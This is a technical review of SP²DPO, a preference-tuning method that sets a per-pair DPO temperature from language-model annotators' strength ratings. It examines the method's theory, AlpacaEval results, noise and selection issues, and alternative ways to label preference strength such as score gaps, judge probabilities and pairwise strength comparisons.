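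The last column illustrates He and colleagues' proof that no fixed weight can reproduce a per-pair β. To imitate a β of 0.3 while keeping the global β at 0.1, a developer would have to multiply the pair's loss by 3 at the start of training and by less than one fifth once the pair's margin reached 15.

The two methods also differ in where training ends up. Suppose that people compare the same two answers many times and choose A in 90% of cases. The average gradient is zero when

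0.9 · σ(−βm) = 0.1 · σ(βm), which gives βm = log 9 ≈ 2.2

The margin that fits the preference depends on β, settling at 7.3 if β is 0.3 and at 73 if β is 0.03. Multiplying all of these comparisons by the same weight doesn't change either margin, because the weight appears on both sides and cancels. It only changes how much this pair counts relative to others.

A margin of 7.3 means that training has multiplied the odds of the winner over the loser by about 1,500 compared with the reference model, and a margin of 73 means it has multiplied them by more than 10³¹. These factors are less extreme than they look because they build up over the hundreds of tokens in an answer. The larger β therefore keeps the model much closer to its starting point, which fits β's original role as the penalty on drift.

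The theory behind DPO complicates the claim that a larger β enforces a preference more strongly, because the final margin equals the reward difference divided by β. If the true reward difference is proportional to the annotators' effective gap, then under a global β a pair with a gap of 1 should end with ten times the margin of a pair with a gap of 0.1. Under SP²DPO the two pairs have βs of 0.3 and 0.057, so the ratio is only 1.9. If training ran to completion, the β schedule would remove most of the difference in strength that the labels were supposed to add.

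Real training may stop well before that point. UltraFeedback has one label per pair, and no finite margin fits a label that never varies, so DPO keeps pushing the margin up without limit, as Rho (2025) explains in *Margin Adaptive DPO*. He et al. trained for a single pass through the data, so how far each pair's margin moved depended on the learning rate and on what the model learned from similar pairs.

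He and colleagues also support varying β with an informal theorem that, for a fixed average β, assigning the larger values to pairs with margins near zero tightens a bound on the expected error. But SP²DPO sets every β before training, when all the margins are exactly zero, so every schedule with the same average meets the condition equally well. After that, training rather than the labels determines whether the margins of high-β pairs stay near zero.

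### The experiment

The students, as He and colleagues call the models they trained, were four open models that had already learned to follow instructions: Qwen3 and Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters each, Mistral with 7 billion, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The team trained them on the labelled UltraFeedback pairs using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added parameters.

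The test was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 everyday prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo chooses between the student's answer and one from a fixed baseline model. He et al.'s main measure is the length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long.

The table compares the length-controlled win rates, in per cent, of SP²DPO and two controls. *Tuned DPO* is ordinary DPO at the best of three global temperatures (0.1, 0.3 and 0.5). *Random β* gives each pair a temperature drawn uniformly between 0.03 and 0.3, regardless of its content.

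| Student | Before training | Random β | Tuned DPO | Full ensemble | Best SP²DPO configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4.81 | 6.02 | 7.45 | 6.82 | 7.55 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38.96 | 39.35 | 41.08 | 41.02 | 42.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.65 | 32.02 | 34.80 | 34.19 | 34.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.68 | not run | 32.57 | not run | 31.23 |

The full ensemble beat random β by 0.80 points on Qwen3, 1.67 on Gemma and 2.17 on Llama. It trailed tuned DPO by 0.63, 0.06 and 0.61 points respectively. The best configuration for each student model beat tuned DPO on Qwen3 and Gemma but scored below it on Llama and Mistral.

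The ensemble did slightly better on raw win rates, which are not adjusted for length. It beat the tuned DPO models by 0.49 points on Qwen3, 0.75 on Gemma and 0.07 on Llama. However, He and colleagues had chosen those DPO models for their length-controlled scores, and on Gemma and Llama, DPO with a different global β had a higher raw win rate than the ensemble.

### Did combining prompts or annotators help?

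The ablations test simpler versions of the pipeline. A single-annotator run uses one annotator and one prompt, a prompt-only ensemble combines three prompts for one annotator, and an annotator-only ensemble combines three annotators for one prompt. Only Gemma and Llama have results for every combination. The table gives average length-controlled win rates, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

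| Labels from | Runs per student | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator, one prompt | 9 | 41.02 (39.20–42.15) | 32.60 (31.75–33.13) |
| One annotator, three prompts | 3 | 41.18 (40.87–41.57) | 33.04 (32.35–33.57) |
| Three annotators, one prompt | 3 | 41.17 (40.52–41.59) | 32.07 (30.82–33.04) |
| Three annotators, three prompts | 1 | 41.02 | 34.19 |

On Gemma, the full ensemble used nine times as many judgements as a single-annotator run but scored the same as those runs did on average. Combining judgements did seem to make the result more predictable. The standard deviation was 0.81 points across the single-annotator runs, 0.36 across the prompt-only ensembles and 0.57 across the annotator-only ensembles.

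On Llama, by contrast, the full ensemble beat all fifteen other SP²DPO runs, which is the best evidence in the experiment for combining both prompts and annotators. But the scatter between runs grew, from 0.51 points across the single-annotator runs to 0.63 with prompt ensembles and 1.14 with annotator ensembles.

With the relative prompt, Llama scored 33.13 when trained on Qwen-Max's labels, 32.22 on GPT-5-mini's and 33.03 on Gemini-2.0-Flash's. Oddly, averaging the three sets of temperatures gave 30.82, which is lower than all three scores, lower than random β and barely above the untrained model. This could be chance variation between training runs, which is a simpler explanation than averaging producing a worse schedule. If chance can move a score by one or two points, it could also account for much of the full ensemble's good result on Llama.

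Nor did any annotator or prompt come out best overall. He and colleagues report the best score that each annotator achieved with any single prompt:

| Student | Qwen-Max | GPT-5-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 6.50 (conservative) | 7.55 (utility-focused) | 6.81 (relative) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.15 (relative) | 41.06 (utility-focused) | 41.47 (utility-focused) |
| Mistral 7B | 30.14 (utility-focused) | 29.94 (utility-focused) | 31.23 (relative) |
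| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.13 (relative) | 33.11 (conservative) | 33.04 (conservative) |

GPT-5-mini's labels were the best for Qwen3 under all three prompts but had the lowest average on Gemma and Llama. He and colleagues take this unevenness as a reason to use an ensemble, since a developer can't know in advance which annotator and prompt will suit a given student. The largest difference, which supports their argument, was on Mistral, where Gemini-2.0-Flash's labels gave 20.98 with the conservative prompt and 31.23 with the relative one. An ensemble could have protected against such a low score, but Mistral was the only student on which they didn't run one. All nine single-annotator runs on Mistral scored below ordinary DPO at the default β of 0.1, which reached 31.26.

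### Noise, selection and a missing control

Some of the differences are too small to mean anything. Each of the 805 prompts accounts for 0.12 points of raw win rate, so the best Qwen3 configuration's 0.10-point lead is smaller than the effect of changing one verdict.

Training adds more noise, and the configurations listed by He and colleagues use one random seed each. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) reports that ordinary DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of 2.27 points over five seeds on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With a 3-billion-parameter model, two seeds gave 16.45% and 12.43%. AlpacaEval may be less sensitive to the seed, but one run per configuration is not enough to tell.

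The selection method also favoured SP²DPO. He and colleagues picked the configuration with the best AlpacaEval score and reported that same score. They chose the global β for DPO in the same way, but from only three candidates, compared with 16 SP²DPO configurations on Gemma. If all 19 runs were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the same as among the single-annotator runs on Gemma, the best of 16 would beat the best of three by about 0.7 points on average. The observed lead on Gemma was 1.07 points.

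Choosing the settings on separate data would have avoided this. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) selected DPO settings by win rate on held-out UltraFeedback prompts and kept AlpacaEval for the final test.

The Gemma comparison has another weakness. He and colleagues state that all methods used the same batch settings, but their detailed list gives two gradient accumulation steps for DPO on Gemma and four for SP²DPO. If the list is right, the SP²DPO runs made half as many updates, each based on twice as many pairs, which could explain some of the difference between the methods.

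The range of global temperatures may also have been too narrow. DPO did best on both Qwen3 and Llama at 0.1, the lowest value in the search. A lower value might have done better still, and SP²DPO could go down to 0.03.

The ensemble's advantage over random β is more consistent, but it could come from useful information in the labels or only from a different average or spread of temperatures. On Gemma and Llama, random β scored below all three global temperatures, even though its average of 0.165 lies between 0.1 and 0.3, so varying β randomly across pairs may itself be harmful. A better control would shuffle the ensemble's own temperatures among the pairs, which would keep their distribution but break their link to the content. The data file includes these temperatures, so the test would need no new annotation.

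AlpacaEval also covers little of what the labels were designed to capture. Safety, Factuality and Instruction are the top three categories in the annotation scheme, but He and colleagues acknowledge that AlpacaEval isn't a comprehensive safety benchmark and doesn't directly test domain-specific factual accuracy or strict compliance with constraints. SP²DPO could therefore have reduced or increased dangerous errors without affecting the score. They leave human evaluation to future work, so the evidence depends on language models at every stage. GPT-4 rated the original answers, three models labelled the gaps and GPT-4 Turbo judged the results. GPT-4 Turbo was not one of the annotators, but it comes from the same company as GPT-5-mini, which was.

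### Is avoiding a β search worth the labels?

He and colleagues argue for the ensemble because one fixed schedule came within 0.63 points of tuned DPO on every student they tried, without a separate β search for each. They don't claim that the ensemble beats tuned DPO.

For a developer who wants to skip the search for β, the relevant alternative is ordinary DPO at a default β, which needs neither a search nor labels. With β at 0.1, it scored 7.45 on Qwen3, 40.59 on Gemma and 34.80 on Llama. Its average across these three models was 27.6, compared with 27.3 for the ensemble. Tuning β improved on this default by 0.49 points on Gemma and 1.31 on Mistral, but gained nothing on Qwen3 or Llama.

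The ensemble looks better against a worse default, a global β of 0.3, which averages 26.9 on the same three students, mainly because Qwen3 falls to 5.14. So the schedule may offer some protection against a badly chosen β. But it required more than half a million annotation calls, while the search it replaced took three training runs per student. The schedule's range also has to be chosen. He and colleagues fixed it at 0.03 to 0.3 without testing alternatives, and another model might need a different one.

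### Other methods that adapt β or weight pairs

SP²DPO sets each pair's temperature, β, from annotators' labels before training. Most related methods instead use the model being trained or a reward model, and they differ in which pairs they give a larger β.

In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) varied β on two versions of a dataset of human preferences. The first kept the original pairs, whose answers tend to be close in quality. For the second, they replaced each losing answer with text from a small language model to widen the gap. For a student with 1.4 billion parameters, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate on the close pairs from 42% to 33%, while a higher β tended to help on the wide-gap pairs. Replacing the losing answers changed their source as well as their quality, so the size of the gap may not be the only cause of the different results.

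Wu and colleagues therefore assign a larger β to pairs with a larger gap, as SP²DPO does. They regard a large β as cautious and use it to stop the model from overfitting to easy pairs, whereas He and colleagues regard it as strong and use it to make the model learn important ones. The gradient table supports both descriptions, at different margins.

Their formula for a single pair is

β_i = β₀ · [1 + α(M_i − M₀)]

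where β₀ is the usual temperature, M_i is the pair's current margin multiplied by β₀, M₀ is a threshold and α sets the strength of the adjustment. Wu and colleagues warn that adjusting β for each pair can make training unstable, so they use one β per batch, based on the batch's average margin. Even then, as Rho points out, β can become negative. This happens when the average falls more than 1/α below the threshold, and the loss then rewards the model for preferring the losers. SP²DPO avoids this problem, because its temperatures are fixed and always positive.

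Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, set β for each pair during training. Their method, ε-DPO, estimates how clearly the model would separate the two answers if β were slightly higher or lower. It approximates this by mixing the outputs of the current model and the reference model, so it needs no extra training runs. If a lower or higher β would separate the answers better, the method uses that β for the pair at that step.

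In practice this raises β for pairs with small margins, the reverse of Wu and colleagues' rule. Both methods nevertheless beat ordinary DPO in reported results. On AlpacaEval 2.0 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the length-controlled win rates are 40.3% for DPO, 43.4% for β-DPO and 46.4% for ε-DPO. Lee and colleagues copied the first two figures from earlier reports instead of rerunning the methods, so differences in set-up may contribute to the gains. If the gains are real, they can't all come from adjusting β to the margin, since the two rules adjust it in opposite directions. ε-DPO also shifts the average β during training, which could explain part of its gain.

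Rho keeps β constant and weights the loss. A separate reward model first estimates the reward difference for each pair. Pairs with a small difference then count for more and pairs with a large one for less, which is the opposite of what He and colleagues intend. Unlike the fixed weight considered earlier, these weights can change the margin that the model settles on, because they depend on which of the two answers won. On a summarisation task with a 7-billion-parameter model, Rho's reported net win rate is about 5% above β-DPO's at ordinary sampling temperatures.

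*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also uses weights, which are meant to make training robust to unreliable labels. It measures the agreement between the model and a label on a scale from −1 (confident disagreement) to 1. In ordinary DPO, a pair's influence on training is proportional to (1 − agreement)/2, so the pairs with the strongest disagreement have the most influence. This helps correct the model when the label is right, but it does harm when the label is wrong. SP²DPO can reduce this harm only if its annotators identified the bad label before training.

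Nobody appears to have independently repeated the SP²DPO experiment. The closest thing to an outside check is Li's comparison, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with ordinary DPO and 19 alternatives, using five seeds for each. None of the alternatives was significantly better than ordinary DPO on GSM8K after correction for multiple comparisons. β-DPO's training was extremely unstable, and it averaged 45.75% against DPO's 49.76%, though that difference was not statistically significant.

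These results don't rule out a modest benefit from adapting β. The best alternative scored 4.12 points above DPO but missed the corrected threshold, so a gain of one or two points could easily have gone undetected. Li used each method's published default settings, and the ranking also depended on model size. SimPO, which uses no reference model, came last at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion. The training pairs came from mathematics problems with definite answers, where rating how much better one answer is than another adds less information than it does in open-ended conversation.

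## Other ways to get a strength label: score gaps, judge probabilities and comparisons between preferences

In SP²DPO, annotators state the size of the difference between two answers as a number. Other researchers have measured preference strength less directly, by scoring the two answers separately, reading the probabilities behind a judge's score, or asking which of two preferences is stronger.

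An invented pair of responses illustrates what each method produces. A user asks at what temperature water boils 3,000 metres above sea level. The preferred response gives the correct answer, about 90°C, and adds that pasta will take longer to cook. The rejected response gives 100°C, which is the boiling point at sea level.

| Method | Question for the model | Possible reply | Strength label |
|---|---|---|---|
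| Score gap | How good is this answer, from 1 to 10? (asked once per answer) | 8 and 5 | 3 |
| Judge probabilities | The same question, but reading the probability of every score | Averages of 8.0 and 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Preference comparison | Is this preference stronger than that one? | Yes | A place in an order, with no number |

### Scoring each answer and subtracting

Score gaps cost nothing extra in a dataset such as UltraFeedback, where every answer already has a score. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, turn the gap into a target probability:

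p = σ(γ × gap)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the score gap in place of the reward difference. The constant γ sets how quickly the probability approaches 1. If γ is 0.3, the boiling-point pair's gap of 3 gives a probability of 0.71, and a gap of 9, the largest possible on this scale, gives 0.94. The DPO loss then becomes

loss = −p · log σ(β · m) − (1 − p) · log σ(−β · m)

where m is again the margin. If p is 1, this is ordinary DPO. If p is lower, the second term pushes back once the model has separated the answers too far, and the two terms balance at

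m = γ × gap / β

With β at 0.1, the boiling-point pair settles at a margin of 9 and a pair with a gap of 9 settles at 27, so a stronger preference ends with a proportionally larger margin. In SP²DPO, a stronger preference ends with a smaller margin, because its higher β lowers the margin at which the pair settles. Two answers with equal scores get a target of 0.5, which holds their margin at 0, while SP²DPO would still push the model slightly towards the listed winner.

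The target depends heavily on γ. When γ is 2.2, one of the values Kim and colleagues plot, a gap of 3 already gives a target of 0.999, almost the same as a gap of 9. They chose γ by its accuracy on validation pairs, which rewards getting the direction of a preference right but not necessarily its strength.

They tested the method on Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, using gaps from two datasets. In UltraFeedback, the gaps came from GPT-4 scores, which they describe as running from 1 to 10. In SHP, a dataset of answers to Reddit posts, the gaps came from users' votes. The table gives MT-Bench scores out of 10.

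| Model | Source of the gap | Ordinary DPO | Target probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | GPT-4 scores | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 7B | GPT-4 scores | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Gemma 2B | Reddit votes | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B | Reddit votes | 6.49 | 7.23 |

The gains were small with GPT-4's scores and much larger with votes. On the votes, ordinary DPO left the 7B model below the 6.84 it had scored before preference training. Kim and colleagues suspect that noise in human preferences is responsible. If so, the gains may have come from keeping every target below 1, as their method does, rather than from the size of each gap. Targets below 1 are enough to stop the model from fitting doubtful labels too closely. Giving every pair the same target, say 0.8, would distinguish the two explanations.

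### Simple scores and moderate gaps

How an annotator produces its scores also affects training. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct score answers from 0 to 9 under six prompts. For each prompt, they built preference pairs from the scores, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them with ordinary DPO, and averaged its results on five benchmarks.

The simplest prompt, which showed one answer at a time, did best with an average of 43.45. Showing two answers side by side gave 41.47, even though the team averaged the scores over both orders. Asking for explanations raised this to 41.75, but the most elaborate prompt, which added detailed guidelines for each task, scored only 40.33. He, Zhang and colleagues suggest that showing two answers at once overloads the annotator's context and that checklists narrow what it considers.

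They also tried a specialised reward model as the scorer. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model ranks the better of two answers first, it scored 94.3 against 84.0 for the Llama model, but the model trained on its labels was 1.4 points worse on average. Accuracy at picking the better answer is therefore a poor guide to how useful a model's scores will be in training.

In these experiments the scores only decided which answers to pair, and DPO ignored the size of the gap. He, Zhang and colleagues compared separate training sets made from pairs with gaps of 1, of 2 or 3, and of 4 or more. Training on gaps of 2 or 3 gave results 1.29 points higher than training on gaps of 1, and 5.42 points higher than training on gaps of 4 or more. The explanation in *AIR* is that small gaps are often noise, while large ones make the task too easy and encourage overfitting.

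The quality of the losing answers may also matter. On a scale that ends at 9, a gap of 4 or more means the loser scored 5 or less, while a gap of 2 can separate a 9 from a 7. In another test, He, Zhang and colleagues kept the mix of gaps constant and varied the winner's score. Pairs whose winner scored at least 8 did 9.35 points better than pairs whose winner scored 6 or less. Subtracting the two scores discards this information, since 9 against 7 and 3 against 1 both give a gap of 2.

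When the team added its improvements one at a time, restricting the data to moderate gaps contributed only 0.45 points, while requiring higher scores contributed 1.36. Even so, the results raise some doubt about methods that give the largest gaps the most influence, as SP²DPO does at the start of training. The comparison isn't exact, because removing a pair differs from changing its β, and a large effective gap can come from one serious error in an otherwise good answer.

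### Reading the judge's probabilities

Whole-number scores produce many ties and hide how sure the judge was. But just before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The usual label is the most probable score, or mode. The alternative is the mean, in which each score counts in proportion to its probability:

mean score = sum over all scores s of s × P(s)

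Suppose a judge gives the winner of the boiling-point pair a 20% chance of scoring 7, 60% of scoring 8 and 20% of scoring 9. It gives the loser a 35% chance of scoring 3, 45% of scoring 5 and 20% of scoring 6. The modes are 8 and 5, a gap of 3, and the means are 8.0 and 4.5, a gap of 3.5. The gap between the means is larger because the judge gave some weight to the possibility that the wrong temperature makes the answer nearly worthless.

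The choice between the mean and the mode matters most when two answers are close. If one answer has a 60% chance of scoring 8 and a 40% chance of scoring 9, while another has a 60% chance of scoring 8 and a 40% chance of scoring 7, both modes are 8 but the means differ by 0.8.

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the mean of the judge's score distribution generally outperformed the mode. If the judge writes nothing before the score, this mean equals the average score from infinitely many calls with the same prompt at a sampling temperature of 1, so one call removes all of the sampling noise. The offsets from the judge and from the prompt's wording remain. The method also requires access to the model's token probabilities, which not every provider offers.

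Written reasoning undermines this advantage. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* also found that asking judges to reason in writing first can narrow the distribution of scores and often lowers accuracy. This is probably because the reasoning commits the judge to a conclusion. Once it has written that 100°C is a serious error, nearly all the probability falls on one low score. It might have called the error minor on another attempt, but detecting that uncertainty now requires sampling the reasoning several times.

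Work on trained judges gives some support for this. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to compare two answers. The model scored 88.1% on RewardBench when trained to write a justification before its verdict and 90.0% when trained to give only the verdict. In *AIR*, however, explanations gave a small gain, so the effect probably depends on the task and on how the label is read.

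The results in *AIR* also conflict with the case for using the mean score. A model trained on labels from the most probable score did 1.4 points better than one trained on probability-weighted labels, and 1.9 points better than one trained on the average of five sampled scores. He, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noise from sampling and from the way models split text into tokens. But labels that match known preferences more closely can still produce a worse training set. Finer scores turn ties into tiny gaps, and pairs with small gaps were less useful in the same study.

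### Asking which preference is stronger

Chittepu and colleagues use comparisons instead of numerical ratings. Their annotator sees two preference pairs, which may have unrelated prompts, and chooses the one with the bigger difference in quality. It might compare the boiling-point pair with a pair of correct answers that differ only in tone.

If the boiling-point preference is stronger, its reward difference should be larger than that of the tone pair. The loss for this comparison is

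loss = −log σ(β · m_strong − c)

where m_strong is the margin of the stronger pair and c is the current value of β · m for the weaker pair. Suppose β · m is 0.2 for the boiling-point pair and 0.4 for the tone pair. Ordinary DPO would give the boiling-point pair a loss of 0.60. Here the loss is 0.80, so training pushes harder to widen that pair's margin.

Training treats c as fixed and adjusts the model only through the stronger pair. Otherwise the model could reduce the loss by reversing its preference in the weaker pair. To stop the margins from growing out of control, Chittepu and colleagues also limit c to between 0 and 10 and calculate it from a slowly updated copy of the model.

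This turns an ordinal answer into a numerical margin. The annotator provides the order, but the spacing comes from the model's own margins, so a second training run could fit the same comparisons with different spacing.

Subtracting one answer's score from the other's cancels a judge's general leniency, because adding a point to both scores leaves the gap unchanged. Comparing two preferences to see which is stronger also cancels a tendency to exaggerate every gap. It does not cancel a bias that affects only some pairs, such as those in which the preferred answer is longer.

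The method also changes how often the model learns from each pair. The main version makes twice as many random comparisons as there are pairs, so each pair appears in four comparisons on average. Only the stronger pair in a comparison trains the model. A preference stronger than 90% of the others trains it about 3.6 times on average, and one stronger than only 10% about 0.4 times. Roughly two thirds of preferences at that lower level never train the model directly and are used only for comparison with stronger ones, whereas SP²DPO learns a little from every pair.

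### GPT-4.1 as the annotator

Chittepu and colleagues tested the idea with labels from GPT-4.1 on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Their prompt describes a preference as stronger when the discrepancy is large and the chosen response is clearly better. It includes one worked example and an instruction not to let order or length affect the decision. GPT-4.1 had to write A, B or C (for a tie or an undecidable case) on the first line and a short explanation on the second. The explanation can't influence the choice because it comes afterwards.

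GPT-4.1 judged 7.9% of the comparisons to be ties, and the team discarded them. On the rest, it agreed with the order of UltraFeedback's score gaps 75.4% of the time. Language models also produced those scores, so either GPT-4.1 or the scores could be wrong when they disagree.

The team then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model in five ways. The table shows, in per cent, each version's win rate against the ordinary DPO model, as judged by a reward model, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

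| Training method | Win rate against DPO | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | – | 7.66 |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 53.1 | 8.37 |
| Margin equal to the score gap | 56.9 | 10.40 |
| Loss multiplied by the score gap | 50.7 | 8.09 |
| Preference comparisons | 62.2 | 11.07 |

Preference comparisons scored highest on both measures, but they beat score-gap margins on AlpacaEval by only 0.67 points, which is smaller than the reported uncertainty of more than a point on each side. They also barely changed how accurately the model ranked held-out pairs (62.98%, against 62.84% for ordinary DPO).

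This test may understate how well score-gap margins can work. Chittepu and colleagues used the raw gaps without a scaling factor like γ, and one point of UltraFeedback score need not equal one unit of reward.

Preference comparisons also required twice as many training updates. To test whether this explained their advantage, the team trained the other methods for two passes on the full dataset, where the labels came from score gaps. None reached the 62.4% win rate of preference comparisons. On a subset of 7,500 pairs, however, the win rate of preference comparisons rose from 57% with one comparison per pair to 71% with two and 77% with four. Score-gap margins reached 60%. The GPT-4.1 experiment used a similarly small dataset and two comparisons per pair, so extra updates may explain part of its gain.

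Tests with corrupted labels gave mixed results on how much the strength information matters. Another version of the method makes every pair the stronger one equally often. On the full dataset, it raised accuracy on held-out pairs from 71.15% to 79.97%, but accuracy was slightly higher still when Chittepu and colleagues replaced the strength labels with coin flips, so the improvement came from the sampling, not the labels. In the random version, coin flips lowered the win rate, which suggests that its labels were useful.

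A second test is hard to reconcile with that. The team flipped compar  labels at five levels of noise, more often when the two preferences were close in strength. The random version's win rate was no lower at the highest level (59%) than at the lowest (56%). If the gaps came from scores between 1 and 10, most labels at the highest level would have been close to random, and even the most lopsided comparison would have kept its correct label only 64% of the time.

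### Do numerical gaps mean anything?

Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, argues that judges are more useful for ordering answers than for measuring them. GPT-4.1-nano, a small and cheap model, scored 480 answers between 0 and 1, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.39 with GPT-5's, which served as the reference. It gave exactly 0.85 to 61% of the answers, so many of the gaps between its scores were zero. The nonzero gaps had the same sign as GPT-5's 73.6% of the time.

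Those figures mostly compare answers to different prompts. Sood also examined 49 pairs of answers to the same prompt, which is closer to preference labelling. The judge tied 23 of them and chose correctly in 22 of the other 26. However, 18 of those 26 involved a deliberately unhelpful system, and the judge got all of them right. It got only four of the remaining eight right, no better than chance. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that this judge struggled both to order close answers and to measure them.

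Sood's solution is to calibrate the gaps against a small set of trusted verdicts, using the formula

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × gap))

This is Kim and colleagues' formula with b in place of γ. Sood fits b to verdicts from a trusted judge, while Kim and colleagues choose γ for the best validation accuracy. The fitted b is 4.26, so a gap of 0.1 implies a 60% chance of winning and a gap of 0.5 implies 89%. The formula assumes that larger gaps are more dependable, and a good test would check this separately at each gap size.

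GPT-4.1-nano is a weak judge by current standards. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges had correlations of at least 0.80 with human scores. Gemini-2.0-Flash, one of the SP²DPO annotators, agreed with people to a degree within the human range.

Good scores for single answers don't guarantee good gaps, however. Suppose that 80% of the variance in a judge's scores reflects real quality and the other 20% is noise. Suppose also that scores for two answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, since some prompts are easier than others. Subtracting the scores cancels much of the real variance that the answers share but keeps the noise from both. The real share of the variance in the gaps is then

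(0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

Gaps are thus noisier than the scores they are calculated from. The rating scale can also add bias. On toxicity ratings, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found a bias above 0.2 points in 73% of judge designs with a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 13% of those with a scale from 0 to 1.

The main evidence for numerical gaps is that they can improve training. When Chittepu and colleagues trained on the full UltraFeedback dataset, margins equal to the score gaps gave a 61.3% win rate against ordinary DPO, while a fixed margin of 1 gave 54.9%. The fixed margin is a better control than ordinary DPO because it shows what a margin achieves without any information about strength. But after a second pass through the data, the fixed margin did better, with a win rate of 57.6% compared with 56.1% for score gaps.

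So a judge's score gaps can help on average over tens of thousands of pairs, at least with suitable training settings. This is a much weaker claim than that a gap of 3 means a preference three times as strong as a gap of 1, or that the gap for a particular pair is correct. Sood's objection applies most strongly to uses that rely on these stronger claims, such as sending pairs with large gaps to an expert.

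### Comparing strength labels with human grades

Even when people do the scoring, score gaps miss many small differences that direct strength ratings capture, though the two measures agree closely overall. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, human annotators scored two answers separately and then graded their preference from −3 to 3. The gap between the helpfulness scores correlated with this grade at 0.90, but in 45.5% of the pairs with equal scores, the annotators consistently preferred one answer.

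The correlation of 0.90 is probably inflated, because the same people gave both kinds of rating in one task and Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar grades for each pair. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 students score answers and compare them on separate occasions, with the items reshuffled. Without any averaging, the correlation between score gaps and direct strength ratings was 0.55. Annotators agreed with each other about equally in both formats, so neither was clearly more reliable.

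Dsouza and Kovatchev also asked four language models to say whether one answer was slightly better, much better or no better than the other. The correlation with human grades was between 0.20 and 0.25 for three of the models, and the smallest model showed none. The largest had only 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the much stronger models that now label data.

In the same study, Dsouza and Kovatchev derived strength labels from the probabilities each model assigned to the two answers. The models they compared agreed closely, with weighted kappas of 0.75 or more, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Most of the comparisons were between two versions of the same model, which helps to explain the close agreement. The models agreed only moderately with people, and less than people agreed with one another. Averaging labels from such models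 would give a stable label that was still a poor match for human judgement.

Reward models do little better unless they learn from graded data. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, tested whether the reward difference between two answers predicts the human grade in HelpSteer2. They divided the range of differences into seven bands, one for each grade from −3 to 3 including 0. With d as the reward difference and t₁ to t₆ as the boundaries between bands, the probability of landing in band k is

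P(band k) = σ(t_k − d) − σ(t_(k−1) − d)

with the outermost boundaries at minus and plus infinity. They first fitted the boundaries to finished reward models whose training had used the grades as margins, weights or target probabilities. These models predicted the exact grade in only 10.9% to 16.1% of 448 test pairs. Random guessing among seven grades would be right about 14% of the time. Training the rewards and boundaries together raised this to 29.7%, with 72.5% of predictions within one grade.

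Learned boundaries can also compensate for a consistent error in the grades. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted labels by one grade, the reward model's average on RewardBench barely changed, even when they shifted every label. But RewardBench only tests whether a model prefers the better answer, so this doesn't show that the model recovered the true strengths.

Even human grades have not always helped in training. Wang and colleagues' reward models scored 91.5% on RewardBench both without the grades and with them as margins, and 92.7% when the grades weighted the loss. With model-made scores, however, Chittepu and colleagues got better answers from margins than from weights. Kaufmann and colleagues used human annotators' "slight" and "clear" labels, but the 0.6-point gain was not statistically significant. They blame noisy labels and an uneven split between the two grades.

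People may judge preference strength better when the question is more concrete. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, human annotators stated how much they would pay for the better answer, which took them roughly 6% to 10% longer than just choosing it. Estimating rewards from these amounts instead of from the choices alone reduced mean squared error by 55.92%. However, amounts from different people are difficult to combine if they value money differently.

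A larger test of model-made labels would be fairly easy to run. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 40,000 pairs with human preferences, whose seven-level grades Afsharrad and colleagues used for training. Current annotators could rate the same pairs by each of the methods above. This would show how closely each kind of label follows human grades and whether the annotators make the same mistakes.

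## How much the wording of the prompt changes a label, and what a median or vote corrects

SP²DPO takes the median of an annotator's ratings under three prompts, which protects the label from one outlier but not from two errors in the same direction. For the gaps of 0.05, 0.06 and 0.90 in the earlier example, the median is 0.06 and the mean is 0.337. If the gaps are instead 0.05, 0.90 and 0.90, and both high ratings are mistakes, the median is 0.90 and the mean, 0.617, is less wrong.

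This protection reduces precision. If the three errors are independent and normally distributed with variance σ², the mean has a variance of 0.333σ² and the median 0.449σ², so the median of three ratings is only about as precise as the mean of 2.2 ratings. The protection is worth this loss only if wild ratings are fairly common.

A majority vote over categories or winners has the same strength and the same weakness. Suppose that each of three wordings independently leads the annotator to misjudge a pair with probability p. The vote is wrong when at least two of them do, which has the probability

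3p²(1 − p) + p³

Voting lowers an error rate of 10% to 2.8%, but it lowers a rate of 40% only to 35% and raises a rate of 60% to 65%. It therefore helps correct mistakes that occur under a few wordings, but makes mistakes that occur under most wordings more likely.

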